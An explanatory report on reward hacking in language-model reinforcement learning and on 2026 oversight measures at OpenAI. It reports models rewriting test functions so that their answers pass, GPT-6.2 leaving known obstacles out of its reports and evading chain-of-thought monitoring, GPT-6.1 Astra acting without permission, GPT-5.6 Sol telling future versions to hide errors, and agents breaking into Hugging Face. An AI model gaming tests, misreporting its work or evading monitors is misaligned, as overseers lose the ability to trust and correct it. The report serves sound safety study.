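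If the starting model's lists follow a bell curve in every direction, D² follows a known distribution (chi-squared), so each answer gets a p-value, the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues suggest flagging answers with a p-value below 0.01, which means a D² above 9.2 when each list has two numbers. The share of answers flagged is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. About 10 in 1,000 ordinary answers should be flagged by chance, so 80 in 1,000 would be a clear warning. Real lists may not follow a bell curve, so a developer should measure how often fresh answers from the starting model are flagged.

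Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers were consistently outliers, while normal answers from the trained model stayed close to the starting model's. They propose using a measure of these outliers to tune settings and to stop a run early. However, GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the result shows that the outliers match GPT-4's judgments of fairly visible failures, such as redundancy and excess caution.

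A well-written financial summary with one invented figure might not be an outlier. The compression could also hide a hack, because InfoRM is trained to discard whatever didn't help predict people's preferences in its training data. And an excellent answer of a kind the starting model never wrote could be an outlier without any gaming.

Miao and colleagues also use the same distance as a reward penalty in place of the usual KL penalty, and they report better results. But a developer who does this can no longer treat a low outlier rate as an independent check.

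### Repairing the task and going back

Once a developer has found a hack, the most direct response is to remove the flaw that lets it earn reward. The loophole in *Steering RL Training* could arise whenever test code runs before the model's answer, because the answer can then redefine the tests. Loading the tests after the answer would prevent this. When the loophole was removed from the start, the trained model hacked in about 0% of its answers, and the researchers needed no detector.

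Clearer instructions may help when a developer can't fully close the loophole. In a single run, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions explaining that the test function checks each case and raises an error if one fails. The final hacking rate was about 21%, but this is weak evidence because results varied so much between runs.

Closing an exploit can come too late to change a policy that already relies on it. If every attempt at a problem uses the exploit after it has stopped working, all the attempts score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The developer then has to go back to a checkpoint from before the exploit became dominant.

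Restarting from an earlier checkpoint without repairing the task probably just repeats the problem. In *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without safeguards, so restarting one of those runs from step 50 would gain little. The checkpoint also has to be free of the exploit, which may start spreading several steps before anyone notices it. Testing several checkpoints for the specific hack is therefore safer than choosing the last one saved before the alarm. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the version it restored had a milder form of the same fault.

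Large developers sometimes rewind a training run. Mowshowitz writes that, according to Anthropic's risk report, the company had to rewind the training of Mythos because of "a rather bad alignment mistake".

### Discarding or penalising hacked rollouts

A developer who can't repair the task quickly can use a detector to screen out hacked rollouts or to penalise them. An earlier section compared the two with imperfect detectors. *Steering RL Training* also tried both with a perfect one, based on the real test results:

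| What the researchers did | Hacked answers after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% |
| Removed the loophole | about 0% |
| Penalised every hack | about 0% |
| Discarded every hack | 0.9% |

The 0.9% surprised the researchers, because no successful hack had contributed to training. They attribute it to correct answers that also replaced the test function, which screening didn't remove. Training reinforced those answers, so the model replaced the function more often, and this led to some real hacks. A penalty directly makes hacks less likely, which seems to have also limited the related habit of replacing the function.

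With either method, the trained model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps something like test tampering persists even without a loophole and interferes with learning.

Screening can fail abruptly when the detector flags many honest attempts. Suppose a batch of 200 rollouts contains 40 hacks, and the detector flags 90% of the hacks and half of the honest attempts. Removing the flagged rollouts leaves four hacks and 80 honest attempts. If all four hacks earn full marks and 5% of the honest attempts are correct, hacks make up half of the top-scoring answers. If the number of hacks in a batch then grows to 120, 12 hacks and only two correct answers remain after screening, so hacks make up 86% of the top-scoring answers even though the detector is as accurate as before. One run that used a probe failed in roughly this way, after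 screening had removed more than half of the rollouts.

Most runs with a detector either prevented hacking altogether or ended with hacking in 40% to 60% of answers. A developer who tries a safeguard only once can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Even three trial runs may not be enough, because a safeguard that fails in one run out of three has a 30% chance of succeeding in all of them.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

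The remaining response is to leave the hack in place and change what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that invites or permits the exploit, then remove the instruction before deployment. They hope the model learns to exploit flaws when asked to, rather than whenever it can.

A model that learns one kind of cheating may start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) examined that spread in a large model. According to *Steering RL Training*, it found that inoculation prompting during production reinforcement learning and penalties from a perfect detector both reduced the spread. It didn't measure whether the inoculated model still hacked once the prompt was removed, or whether the model became worse at its tasks.

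*Steering RL Training* measured those two things but not the spread. The researchers tried prompts that told the model its only objective was to pass the tests, or asked it to look for loopholes as part of an audit of the training environment, sometimes adding a description of the exact loophole. As intended, the model hacked during training in every run but one. When the researchers tested it without the prompt, it hacked at low rates in some runs, while in others it had learned the hack almost completely. A prompt that described the loophole protected best, but it also damaged coding performance most.

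The two sets of results are compatible, since a model might keep one cheat without generalising it to other misconduct. But they suggest that inoculation is a poor way to remove a known hack. A developer who can describe the exact loophole can usually repair it, and the researchers note that naming the loophole makes the method much less general. Inoculation is easier to justify as a precaution against hacks that nobody has found. General prompts matter most for that purpose, and in these experiments their protection against the hack itself was modest and unreliable.

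Earlier work found that inoculation reduced hacking in a 7-billion-parameter model that learned by imitation, and the effect again varied widely between prompts. A developer using the method in reinforcement learning should therefore test the chosen prompt over several runs, and measure both hacking and wider misbehaviour with the prompt removed.

### OpenAI's stage reviews and safety cases

A training team decides on these responses. During 2026, OpenAI also began to describe formal points at which a run or a model must stop until someone reviews it. It did so mainly because, in July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

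In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company held back its largest planned run while it did smaller-scale training to see how models behaved. OpenAI also began requiring live monitoring when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Detectors use the model's internal activity to flag suspicious behaviour, and more advanced automated systems investigate it. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Anthropic also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning, according to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

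On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, built around safety cases. Under the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic added that the argument should be clear enough for others to check and should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

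Several of the guidelines concern rewards directly. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, developers should:

- use AI agents and manual review to find flaws in training data, so that training doesn't reinforce reward hacks
- tune graders so that they penalise attempts to exploit the environment
- keep the model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders
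- track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels that block further progress
- monitor live, with a system that can alert a person and pause the run automatically

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines describe good practice for reinforcement learning only, and no outside body enforces them.

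In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Throughout training, it says, it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and evaluates how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In the research stage, it says it relies mainly on containment, with no live internet access for frontier training, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

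OpenAI controls these reviews. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hoped to keep the base model and run new reinforcement learning on it, which amounts to going back to a very early checkpoint.

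Its successor passed despite some faults of its own. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. So OpenAI's review can block a model for getting worse, but it allows some measures to decline. That may be reasonable for a small regression in one test, but regressions in monitoring and test awareness are more worrying because later reviews depend on effective monitoring and on models not recognising tests.

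RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarises an OpenAI article that recommends combining fixed tests with observation of real use and audits in which AI agents search for failures. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and models can learn to recognise the tests. The audits can find new failures but don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary work.

### What outsiders have agreed to check

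On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff, depending on the assessment.

Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to reward signals. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine the claims that training did not incentivise subversion (covert work against the developer's intentions), that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One reason to examine these claims is that OpenAI had already reported, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that GPT-5.6 Sol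 began during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

UA.News says Apollo will get the results of training runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. That should make the first claim testable. Apollo could look for rollouts that contain subversion and compare their rewards with those of other attempts at the same task. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts evade a safeguard and all 3 score 1, while 4 of the other 13 score 1 and the rest score 0. Under GRPO, each of the 3 has an advantage of about +1.1, so training would make evasion more likely on that task, whether or not the developer intended it.

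Finding no such rollouts would prove less. If Apollo read 100,000 randomly chosen rollouts and found no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence, or 30,000 cases in a run of a billion rollouts. This assumes that Apollo recognises subversion when it reads it, which Apollo's fourth claim addresses.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, the first on training incentives. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

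METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

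Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that the engagements are short, that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. Mowshowitz still thinks the four were good choices and the investigations are worth having.

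These agreements are commitments to investigate, and the only outside findings so far are narrower in scope. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults the company missed, but it isn't evidence about whether OpenAI's rewards encourage the right behaviour.

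Outside assessment also has limits that better access wouldn't remove. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship between evaluators and AI companies, potential conflicts of interest and a lack of uniform rules. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings.

### Gates for models and gates for signals

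None of these gates applies specifically to a new reward signal. OpenAI's reviews happen when a model moves from one stage to the next, so adding a grader in the middle of a research run wouldn't trigger one by itself. Apollo will assess whether training as a whole rewarded subversion, and METR will assess one run.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A reward or scoring signal that made a model harder to monitor could matter at that threshold, but only through its effect on the finished model.

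The September guidelines come closest to a rule for new signals, because any grader, including a new one, would have to penalise exploits and not use the model's reasoning. They set conditions for a grader's design but don't cover how a developer should decide that a particular grader is ready to train a model.

Testing the whole model can still reveal the effects of a bad signal, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the developer then knows only that the model deceives users or exceeds its authority, and has to work out which of many rewards, datasets and environments caused the behavior. This is much easier if the training system stored each signal's score separately for every rollout. If it stored only the combined reward, even an assessor with full access to the run would struggle to identify the signal responsible.
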